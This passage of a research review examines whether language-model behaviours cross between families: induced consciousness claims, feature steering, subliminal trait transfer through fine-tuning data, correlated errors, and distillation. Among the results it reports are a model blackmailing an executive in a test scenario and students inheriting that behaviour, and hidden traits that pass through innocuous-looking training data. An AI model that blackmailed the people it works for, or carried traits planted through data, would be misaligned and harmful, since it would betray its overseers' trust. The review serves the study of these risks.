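Berg and colleagues describe the common state as a possible "attractor". An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. In a summary of the experiments, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) write that the models may be accessing "some shared computational state".

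The adjective test doesn't really test whether different starting points lead to the same place, because all the models started from the same prompt. To test that, the researchers would need to start from unrelated conversations, or interrupt the model partway, and see whether it returned to the same descriptions. Even if it did, that would show an attractor in the text, not necessarily in the models' internal processes.

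The argument also depends on how surprising it is that the models describe themselves similarly. Berg and colleagues expected different training data to lead to different descriptions, but much of that data probably overlaps, and all of it includes people writing about meditation and attention.

They also tested whether the effect carried over to another task. After the induction or a control, each model worked on 50 paradoxical requests, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while admitting that it doesn't, and then commented on any sense of inner conflict. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how far the comment described a present, first-person feeling. Ratings were highest after the induction, but the induction's instructions were still in the conversation, so the models may have kept following them. The zero-shot control had the second-highest ratings, above the history and conceptual controls, which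 suggests that an earlier task can lower these ratings as well as raise them.

### Steering one open model

Berg and colleagues looked inside only one model, Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B, which was not among the seven, so they have no internal evidence from GPT, Claude or Gemini. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Researchers label each feature according to the kind of text that activates it. The team picked six features whose labels related to deception or role-play, ran the induction, and asked Llama directly whether it was conscious.

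Without steering, Llama claimed to be conscious in 30% of runs. It did so in 96% of 50 trials when the researchers suppressed random groups of its role-play features, and in 16% when they amplified them. They argue that if Llama claimed to be conscious because it was playing a part, amplifying these features should have produced more claims. They suggest that Llama may instead be role-playing when it denies being conscious.

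In the three control conditions, neither suppressing nor amplifying the deception features produced any claims. Suppression didn't make Llama write violent, sexual or toxic text, so it apparently didn't remove the effects of safety training in general. Llama also answered more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with the features suppressed (0.44) than with them amplified (0.20). That comparison doesn't show which intervention changed its truthfulness, since amplifying deception features could easily make a model less accurate by itself.

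This evidence makes it unlikely that Llama's claims to be conscious are deliberate pretence driven by the labelled features. Several other explanations remain possible. *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a survey sympathetic to the experiment, points out that suppressing the features might bring out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model absorbed from human writing. Berg and colleagues accept something close to this. A model could imitate human descriptions of inner life without representing the imitation as role-play, in which case role-play features wouldn't respond to it.

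Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, suggest that steering might change what the model represents as true about itself rather than stop it from lying. They cite work in which a model's self-descriptions moved along a single direction as the model left its default assistant character.

The feature labels may be misleading. One of the six features is labelled as maintaining role-play by concealing an artificial nature. If that label is accurate, amplifying the feature should make Llama less willing to say it is a machine, but none of the runs at the two strongest settings produced a claim to be conscious. This could be striking support for the researchers' reading, or the label could be a poor description of what the feature does after this prompt.

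*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) shows how easily such labels can be wrong. Its researchers built a steering direction from pairs of answers that claim or deny consciousness. In both models they tested, adding this direction changed the models' ratings of whether they had feelings by almost the same amount as their ratings of whether they held a passport or a driver's licence. The direction seemed to make the models answer yes to any question about themselves. Berg and colleagues used a set of features rather than this direction, but asking Llama about passports would be an easy check on those features too.

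Even if Berg and colleagues are right about Llama, extending their conclusion to the closed models is a guess, and there is some reason to doubt that Llama is a good stand-in for Claude. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* reports that, in forthcoming work by Berg and two colleagues, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B left to talk freely do not enter the "spiritual bliss" exchanges that Claude is known for. They do when the researchers amplify features for sincerity, but not when they amplify agreeableness. So Llama can produce the behaviour, but it needs an intervention that Claude doesn't. This is equally compatible with a shared mechanism that differs in strength between the models and with two mechanisms that produce similar text.

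### The induction on other open models

Kaiser and Enderby included a version of the induction in a larger study of open Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models. Across models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, they found that the models generally attributed consciousness to humans and denied it of themselves. They asked 51 general questions in several forms, such as whether it is true that "you" are conscious, that "you" are *not* conscious, and that humans are. They then measured the probability of a "yes". These are the averages before and after the induction:

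| Model | "You are" | "You are not" | "Humans are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.68 → 0.31 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.82 → 0.47 | 0.96 → 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.81 → 0.29 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

The first column shows that all three models became more willing to say they were conscious, as in the earlier experiment. The other two columns make this look less like a claim to be conscious. A model that now claimed to be conscious should say yes to "you are" and no to "you are not", but after the induction, none of the three said yes to "you are" more often than to "you are not". Qwen and Llama also became much less sure that *humans* are conscious. The induction seems to have made their answers less definite in general.

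Kaiser and Enderby add that much of the rise in the first column came from a few questions, including one about attending to one's own mental states. Qwen's written reasoning in particular was often incoherent after the induction. Kaiser and Enderby also trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it treats "yes" as the true answer. For questions about the model itself, the classifier's average reading fell from 0.11 to 0.05 in Qwen, stayed about level in Llama (0.20 to 0.22) and rose from 0.15 to 0.27 in GPT-OSS. These results show little sign of a common internal change, but the classifier may work less well after this prompt, since its readings for questions about humans also fell sharply in Qwen and Llama.

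This experiment used models smaller than the leading commercial ones and required yes-or-no answers, so it was not an exact repeat of the original. The format probably matters a lot, because Berg and colleagues' Llama model answered yes only 30% of the time when they asked it directly and left its features alone. The near-perfect rates in GPT and Claude came from an open question that invited a description. A useful next test would be to ask GPT-4o and Claude Kaiser and Enderby's questions, particularly the negated ones, after the same induction.

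### How steady is the induced state?

If the induction takes a model to a stable state, its reports should be fairly similar across runs. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, tested this on Gemini. They asked four questions about the model's experience after the induction, four open philosophical questions on subjects such as free will, and four questions with checkable answers. They asked each question in 30 fresh conversations, reduced every answer to a short statement of its main claim, embedded the statements, and defined instability as 1 minus their mean similarity.

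Gemini's instability averaged 0.343 for the self-referential questions, 0.192 for the philosophical ones and 0.105 for the checkable ones. All four self-referential questions scored higher than any of the other eight. Gemini was less consistent about its own state than about free will. This is some evidence against a stable attractor, but it doesn't refute it. Only the self-referential questions followed an induction, so either the induction or the subject could have caused the difference. The measure also can't reliably distinguish a change of position from a change of wording.

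An instability of 0.343 is a mean similarity of 0.657, which happens to be the figure that Berg and colleagues present as convergence. The two results aren't comparable, because the teams used different embedding models on different kinds of text. A similarity of 0.657 can't be judged high or low without a comparison.

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) looked for a link between such reports and what happens inside the model. Unlike the induction above, Dadfar's prompt asks a model to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing in one response and to invent words for what it finds. In earlier runs, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 had invented overlapping vocabulary, with words such as "shimmer", "pulse" and "loop".

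Dadfar used open models to compare words with activations. In 50 runs of a Llama 3.1 model, "loop" words were more common when the size of the activations changed less from one token to the next (a correlation of 0.44). When Llama wrote about roller coasters and other external subjects, the same words were nine times as frequent but showed almost no such correlation (0.05). Qwen 2.5-32B used other words more, such as "mirror" and "expand", and these correlated with the strength of slow oscillations in activation size.

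Dadfar takes this as evidence that self-reports can track internal states in both models. That may be right, but a correlation of 0.44 is weaker evidence if it is one of many possible pairings of words and measurements. If anything, the result counts against a state shared across models, because the two open models used different words, and those words correlated with different measurements. Overlapping vocabulary in Claude, ChatGPT and Grok therefore doesn't show that "loop" refers to the same thing in each model, or that it refers to anything.

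### What if the disclaimer is the common part?

Six of the seven models in the original experiment almost never reported an experience in any control condition. Their makers very likely trained them not to, and the published denials are nearly interchangeable. Perhaps the families share a learned disclaimer, and the induction works by getting past it.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) offers some support for this. Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Maczan removed the template from eight open models of at most 9 billion parameters, drawn from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, and gave them prompts that invited them to talk about themselves. Disclaimers fell from 53% of responses to 36%, while language such as "I feel" rose from 1% to 15%. Both changes occurred in all eight models. A change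 unrelated to introspection can therefore make models from four developers talk more about feelings.

Maczan then computed a separate disclaimer direction for each of three models. Adding it to a model running without its template brought disclaimers back to at least their usual level, and subtracting it with the template in place reduced them. A random direction of the same size had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimers by 25 points, which makes the Qwen result less certain.

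But the disclaimer can't explain the whole effect. Removing the template raised talk of feelings to only 15%, far below the 66% to 100% that the induction produced in larger models. When Maczan weakened the disclaimer direction directly, talk of feelings mostly stayed the same. The induction therefore probably makes the standard denial less likely and also tells the model what to write instead. Both would work in any family trained to give a similar denial, without a special state of self-reference. Claude 4 Opus fits this account reasonably well. Its denial seems to be weaker when nobody mentions consciousness, and in that case the induction had nothing left to add.

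### The same role in three families

One might still object that the induction can't be just a request for a certain style, because some models resist such requests. Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured this resistance in June 2026 with a set of tests called Personascope. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B the same prompts to play Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader or Marie Curie. They scored persona depth and value drift separately, each from 0 to 1. Persona depth is how firmly the model speaks as the character, including when someone asks it to step out of the role. Value drift is mainly how much worse its answers to harmful or morally loaded questions get.

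Llama reached a depth of 0.96 under a system prompt, against 0.35 for Claude, which rarely refused the questions about its identity but mostly answered as itself. The same two-sentence prompt therefore had very different effects in different families, whereas Berg and colleagues' self-referential induction worked on every Claude model they tried, apart from the one already at 100%. This is a modest point in their favour, since it suggests that Claude doesn't take on just any character that a prompt describes. But they didn't test Haiku 4.5, and they asked Claude to attend closely to the present moment, not to be someone else.

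A model can also change its voice without changing much else. With GPT-4.1, the sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" alone produced a depth of 0.85 but a value drift of only 0.18. A longer prompt that also told the model to answer in character raised these to 0.99 and 0.64. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with one of the spiral seeds Lopez had collected. It took on the spiral persona with a depth of 0.81, but it refused all 40 harmful requests and scored close to normal on tests of its values, so its mystical prose alone could suggest a larger change than the tests found.

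Berczi and colleagues usually collected only eight samples per question, but when they rechecked four GPT-4.1 versions of Voldemort with a second judge, the depth scores were almost the same. They also found that the wording of a question could matter as much as the model. In one test, a leading question got the expected answer 80% of the time, while an open question never got it.

Berg and colleagues asked the seven closed models to describe their experience, but didn't ask them to drop any role they might be playing and answer again. Personascope already contains such a question. Putting it to GPT, Claude and Gemini after the induction would show whether all three families are equally likely to maintain their claims, and it requires only black-box access.

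## Do traits carried by training data cross between families?

A prompt affects a model only while it is part of the conversation, whereas fine-tuning on training data has a lasting effect because it changes the weights. A customer can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights by uploading examples to the maker's fine-tuning service. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait, so a customer who reads every example may still not know what the model will learn. This usually happens only when a closely related model wrote the data. The self-referential induction, by contrast, worked in three families without any adaptation.

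### Learning to like owls from numbers

Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. In their main experiment, one copy of a model, the teacher, gets a system prompt such as "You love owls" and then requests to continue short lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the teacher continues 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on. Cloud and colleagues keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on them. The student never sees the sentence about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often says owl.

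Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's answers, so the experiment needs a control student trained on numbers from a copy of the teacher without the system prompt. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, included this control when they repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. Their Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-favouring teacher named him in about 78%. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

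Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning both start from the same weights. To measure how much difference this makes, Feng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them under the same settings. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

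### The argument from shared weights

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why the starting weights should matter. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights θ, and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an input *x*, let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its weights change by

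step = η *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η |*J*Δ|²

which is never negative. To a first approximation, copying the teacher on *any* input moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst not at all. The input could be a list of numbers or pure noise.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its preference for a certain number is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Raising *a* to 1 makes the teacher like owls and also raises its preference for the number to 1. The student then trains only to match that preference. Since *a* and *b* affect the preference equally, training raises each to 0.5, so the student's liking for owls also rises to 0.5. In a model from another family, the liking for owls might be *a* − *b*, and the same training would leave it at 0.

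Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. They trained a student with the teacher's starting weights only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student could then classify digits it had never seen.

### How closely must the models match?

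The argument guarantees nothing when the starting weights differ, but it doesn't prove that transfer is impossible. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small open models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with a billion. Some pairs shared the random weights from which pretraining began but saw the training text in a different order, or saw different text. Others shared neither. The researchers tried many training settings and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

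| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
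| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, which for the last row would rarely give more than about 4%. So transfer can cross between families, and a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. Transfer is much weaker without one, though, and the right-hand column overstates it for the mismatched pairs because it leaves out all the students that didn't beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that made the students worse at ordinary text.

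The second row, perhaps the most informative, shows that training two Pythia models on the same text in a different order removed most of the effect, even though they began pretraining with identical random weights. In OLMo, sharing the initial weights made no clear difference. The effect seems to depend on whether teacher and student are the same *finished* model.

One failed attempt to transfer a trait between two families is weak evidence that nothing can cross, because the failure may also come from the training method, the amount of data or the choice of teacher and student. When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving Qwen, the student named the cat only 3% of the time if they updated all its weights, but 87% of the time if they let each weight matrix change only along a single direction. Updating all the weights did work with 500,000 sequences. Tang and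 colleagues found that some models are good teachers but poor students, so swapping the roles can change the result a great deal.

### Does the student learn a steering direction?

The argument from shared weights is about a teacher whose weights have changed, but in the owl experiment the teacher only has a system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an account that covers this case. They defined the teacher's direction as the average difference between a model's activations under the trait prompt and under a neutral prompt. As fine-tuning progressed, the shift in the student's activations aligned increasingly with the teacher's direction. For students of neutral teachers, the cosine similarity between the shift and that direction stayed at about 0.1.

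When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, with the system prompt still in place, nearly all of the transfer was prevented. When they steered a model along the direction without a system prompt, its numbers passed on the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along its learned direction removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

On this account, adding an owl direction to a model's activations makes the model talk about owls and slightly changes unrelated habits, such as which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk of owls but leaves the number habits. A student built on the same model can reproduce those habits by learning the same direction, which also makes it talk about owls. In another model, the numbers have no such connection to owls.

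The account predicts that a trait won't pass to the student if steering can't produce it. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.75) between how well steering worked in Qwen and how well the trait transferred. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those four preferences reached the student. But Feng and colleagues later got preferences for rabbits and frogs to transfer strongly in the same Qwen model, using the single-direction method and a carefully chosen learning rate. They counted mentions of the animal in everyday answers rather than stated favourites, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the prediction seems to hold often but not always. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues could no longer detect the link between steering and transfer once they allowed for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

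To explain why traits transfer within a model family but not between families, Blank and colleagues tested whether steering a model toward a trait helps it predict text written under that trait. They extracted directions for ten traits from Qwen and from OLMo, steered each model with its own directions, and measured how well it then predicted text that either model had written under the same trait. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text, but it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. With two versions of OLMo 3, a chat model and a reasoning model, steering helped each model predict both its own text and the other's.

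Steering OLMo also didn't help it predict Qwen's unfiltered text, which openly expressed the trait. If the only obstacle were that the numbers are meaningless to another family, steering with a direction for happiness should have helped OLMo predict openly happy writing. Perhaps Qwen and OLMo express happiness in different words.

### Matched pairs that disagree

Sharing a base model isn't always enough for a trait to transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen, Gemma and Mistral's Ministral, always using the same model as teacher and student. The effect was largest in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. Ministral showed almost no effect for any type of preference (animals, actors or politicians) or data (numbers or chess moves). Even in Qwen, students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals *less* often than the control did.

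Ministral might also have shown the effect if it had been trained with a different learning rate. The researchers used one training recipe for all three models, and Feng and colleagues' results show that much depends on the recipe. Finding out what makes Ministral different could still help prevent the effect, as the researchers suggest.

A more sensitive measure gives some reason to think so. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, looked at the probabilities of all the possible answers instead of counting how often the student names the teacher's favourite. For a teacher with trait *z* and a possible answer *z*′, they averaged

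log [*p*<sub>after</sub>(*z*′) / *p*<sub>before</sub>(*z*′)]

over ten questions, where the two probabilities are the student's before and after training. With 30 traits, this gives a 30-by-30 trait-transfer matrix. It shows that students often overshoot into neighbouring traits. When the teacher favoured emerald, for instance, the student's probability of answering "green" could rise by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases.

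In all five models, including an earlier one from Mistral, the gains cluster among similar colours, related animals and cities in the same region. To compare models, Zhao and Zhong averaged the matrices into six groups of traits per category. The median correlation between two models' group averages was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals.

These correlations are easy to overinterpret, because in every model a trait spills over mostly into its own group, and that alone would make the averages correlate. Any model that has learned that emerald is a kind of green could show the pattern. The clusters do suggest that the families group traits in similar ways, even if a list of numbers that leads to green in one family has no such effect in another. They are not evidence that a trait can cross between families, because each teacher and its student were always copies of the same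 model.

### Which clues are visible in the text?

Some datasets of ordinary text carry a trait into students from other families, even after filtering for explicit mentions. The most likely reason is that the filters miss clues that any model can learn from. Feng and colleagues checked one such dataset, written by a teacher that favoured Catholicism. About one row in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A second language model, given the original filtering instructions, rejected about half of the sampled rows containing such a word, against 2% of the others. When the researchers regenerated the data and filtered it with this stricter judge, students named Catholicism about half as often. They used only a Gemma student and one training run per setting, but the result suggests that visible clues caused a good part of the effect.

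Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for signs of bias spread too thinly to show up in any single row. They embedded each answer, subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They used the words closest to this average to identify the topic of the bias. This method scored 0.83 when they compared against a clean copy of the teacher and 0.46 when they used other models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

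The clues to the same bias differed across the three teachers. For a fondness for the United Kingdom, the closest words for GPT-4.1 included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". For Gemma they included "Antiques", "Vintage" and "Pub", and for Qwen "Enjoy", "Celebrate" and "Welcome". Any reader could connect the first two lists to the United Kingdom, but Qwen's words could appear in almost any cheerful advertisement. Jürß and Liò didn't train any students, so they showed only that the clues exist, not that they cause the transfer. They suggest testing next whether the words a teacher uses predict how well its bias transfers.

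The clues are harder to find for traits that a model already has than for those a researcher gives it. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) fine-tuned models from one family on another family's answers to 20,000 ordinary requests. Gemma 3 tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen student trained on Gemma's answers expressed more distress than one trained on Llama's, even after Conmy removed every exchange that a judge had flagged for negative emotion. The effect was mild, averaging about 0.7 on a scale of 10. Conmy also tested whether the distress came from Qwen learning to identify as Gemma. Removing answers that mentioned Gemma or Google changed what the student said about its identity but not how much distress it expressed.

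Another trait was blackmail, tested in the scenario from Anthropic's experiment. Gemma 4 blackmailed the executive in nearly every run. After training on its answers, Nvidia's Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%, while a Qwen student's stayed at 0% to 1%. Conmy suspected that the role-play requests in the training data were responsible. Deleting them made no difference, but having a well-behaved model answer them instead cut the rate to 8.7%. The role-play answers therefore can't be the only source of the trait, although good examples of role-play seem to counteract it. In a third test, a Llama student trained on Qwen's answers denied about 35% of documented facts that the Chinese government disputes, up from about 1% before training. Only four of the 20,000 exchanges had been about such topics, and Conmy had removed them. Broader political content may be responsible, but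 the cause is unknown.

This can also happen outside experiments. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces a Gemini model's confusion about the date, and its blackmail in the same scenario, largely to the model that wrote its fine-tuning data. Two chatbots may therefore share an odd habit because one learned it from the other's answers, which matters more when companies train on their rivals' outputs.

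### Meaning and coordinates

Data can apparently carry a trait in two ways. It may contain something that any competent reader would connect with the trait, such as British slang. Or it may contain patterns that produce the trait only in a model with the same internal coordinates, meaning the same assignment of directions to concepts. Models with different coordinates are like two libraries that both keep books on owls next to books on hawks but number their shelves differently. A visitor told to look next to the hawks will find the owls in either library, but a shelf number works in only one.

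Tang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to separating the two. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, rather than training it on finished text. This gives the student more information, because the probabilities include one for "bear" even where the text never mentions bears. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a related version that left animal names out of the comparison, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. Between copies of the same model, the effect shrank sharply but didn't disappear. The readable part of the signal seems to have crossed between models, while the rest seems to have worked only where the coordinates matched.

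A trait can fail to cross between families even when the training data is plain English. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary requests unrelated to counting. Presumably nothing in its answers explained how to count letters. A student built on the same Qwen model as the teacher still got better at counting letters after training on these answers, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

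A signal tied to one model's coordinates can still be visible in the data. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a reply. Between copies of the same model, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Anyone can count those numbers, but a person can't tell from the counts which animal the teacher preferred.

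The small effect that Feng and colleagues found in Llama could have either of two causes. Qwen's and Llama's coordinates may overlap slightly, or the numbers may have a faint meaning that both models learned from human writing, such as the link between nine and cats, which are said to have nine lives.

When someone copies a prompt from one company's chatbot to another's, only the text transfers, so the prompt faces the same limits as training data. The blackmail scenario works through its meaning, which other models can also interpret, while the nine-token fragment seems to depend more on one model's internal coordinates. A signal tied to those coordinates would normally need translating before it worked in another model, and researchers who move directions between models try to do this translation.

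## How independent are the model families being compared?

Conmy's student models showed distress and blackmail after training on another family's ordinary answers, and AI companies also train on each other's outputs outside experiments. This weakens the premise that makes transfer interesting, that agreement between GPT, Claude and Qwen is surprising because different companies trained them separately. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the models learned a behaviour from a shared source than if each developed it independently. Language models have several possible shared sources, which would produce different kinds of agreement.

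### How much agreement would chance produce?

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on correctness 68% of the time without having anything in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard correction, which expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

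κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, so 80% agreement is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. It is still some evidence, because two such models are both wrong on 10 questions in every 100, compared with the four expected if they were independent.

This version counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues therefore built a stricter measure that compares the probabilities the models give to each possible answer. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

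Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement, whereas raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 13.5.

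Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though. Most people who get the capital of Australia wrong say Sydney, without copying one another. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the link with accuracy, because two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. The same researchers had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and found that the models' departures from a human rating correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation is built in, because both models' departures are measured from the same human's rating.

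Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a better baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they estimate from the other 36 how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. This accounts for tempting wrong answers like Sydney, but it also subtracts any dependence that all the models share, because the other 36 were presumably trained on much the same web text. Human answers to the same questions would make a more useful baseline, although people share misconceptions too.

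Models from different companies can also be closely related. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both failed about 22% of the questions on the first leaderboard, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. The researchers knew of no published connection between the models. Counting them as two families would almost certainly be a mistake, whether one derives from the other or the leaderboard's records were mixed up.

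### Overlapping web text

All the large families learn from text on the public web. Some evidence that this leaves a trace in their outputs comes from Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, who borrowed a method from genetics to draw family trees of 111 open and 45 closed models. They took short fragments of mathematics or code, had each model continue every fragment many times, and recorded the first four characters of each continuation. The similarity of two models is then the cosine similarity between their lists of continuation frequencies:

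*S* = Σ *P*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub> / √(Σ *P*<sub>1</sub>² · Σ *P*<sub>2</sub>²)

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are how often each model gives a particular continuation of a particular fragment, and the sums run over all fragments and continuations. A standard algorithm turns the distances, −log *S*, into a tree. For five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry was public, the tree built from the mathematics fragments matched the true one exactly.

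Most open families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, formed their own clusters, so training on similar web text had not made them indistinguishable. The main exception was a mixed group of OPT, Pythia and Falcon models, which come from three different makers but all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some early GPT-3 models were close to this group, and Yax and colleagues suggest that they may have trained on Common Crawl too. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that overlapping data makes outputs more alike. The same distances predict benchmark scores fairly well (an average correlation of 0.68), so the models in the mixed group may be close partly because they are about equally capable.

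Web text could explain why models share facts, misconceptions and stock phrases, and why they pick the same obvious answer to an open question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The average embedding similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for an advertisement for phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

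These numbers look more striking than they are because even answers with different ideas score high on this scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold the paper examined. Two advertisements for phone cases, for example, will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. However, the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains.

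Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2% in the earlier work's data, which came from 43 open models. The comparison is so common in English that a model hardly needs to pick it up from another model. Time was also among the topics with the least varied answers, out of the 12 they tried.

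Neither team collected answers from people. Wenger and Kenett did for other creative tasks and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do. A common language alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the similarity. One reason may be that training makes the most conventional answer even more common than it was in the training text. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which a model's programs varied less than those in its training data, and the output of models trained on human feedback varied least.

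### Chatbot transcripts and distillation

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the web has also contained a lot of chatbot-written text. One example is WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, which supplied the requests for the *Artificial Hivemind* experiment. A model trained on recent web text can therefore pick up a rival model's phrases without its developer intending it. This could spread verbal tics, standard disclaimers and perhaps the spiral talk that users posted in 2025. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination by machine-written text as a possible cause of the similarity they found, but they didn't test it. One test would be to compare models whose training text predates ChatGPT's release with later models of similar ability.

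In distillation, a company deliberately trains a model on another model's outputs. Companies commonly and legitimately do this with their own models, but many forbid rivals to do it. The evidence that rivals do it anyway became much stronger in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among the misuse the company disrupted up to August. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba.

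In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six Chinese companies that they say distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. For example, Moonshot allegedly used outputs from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2 and outputs from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

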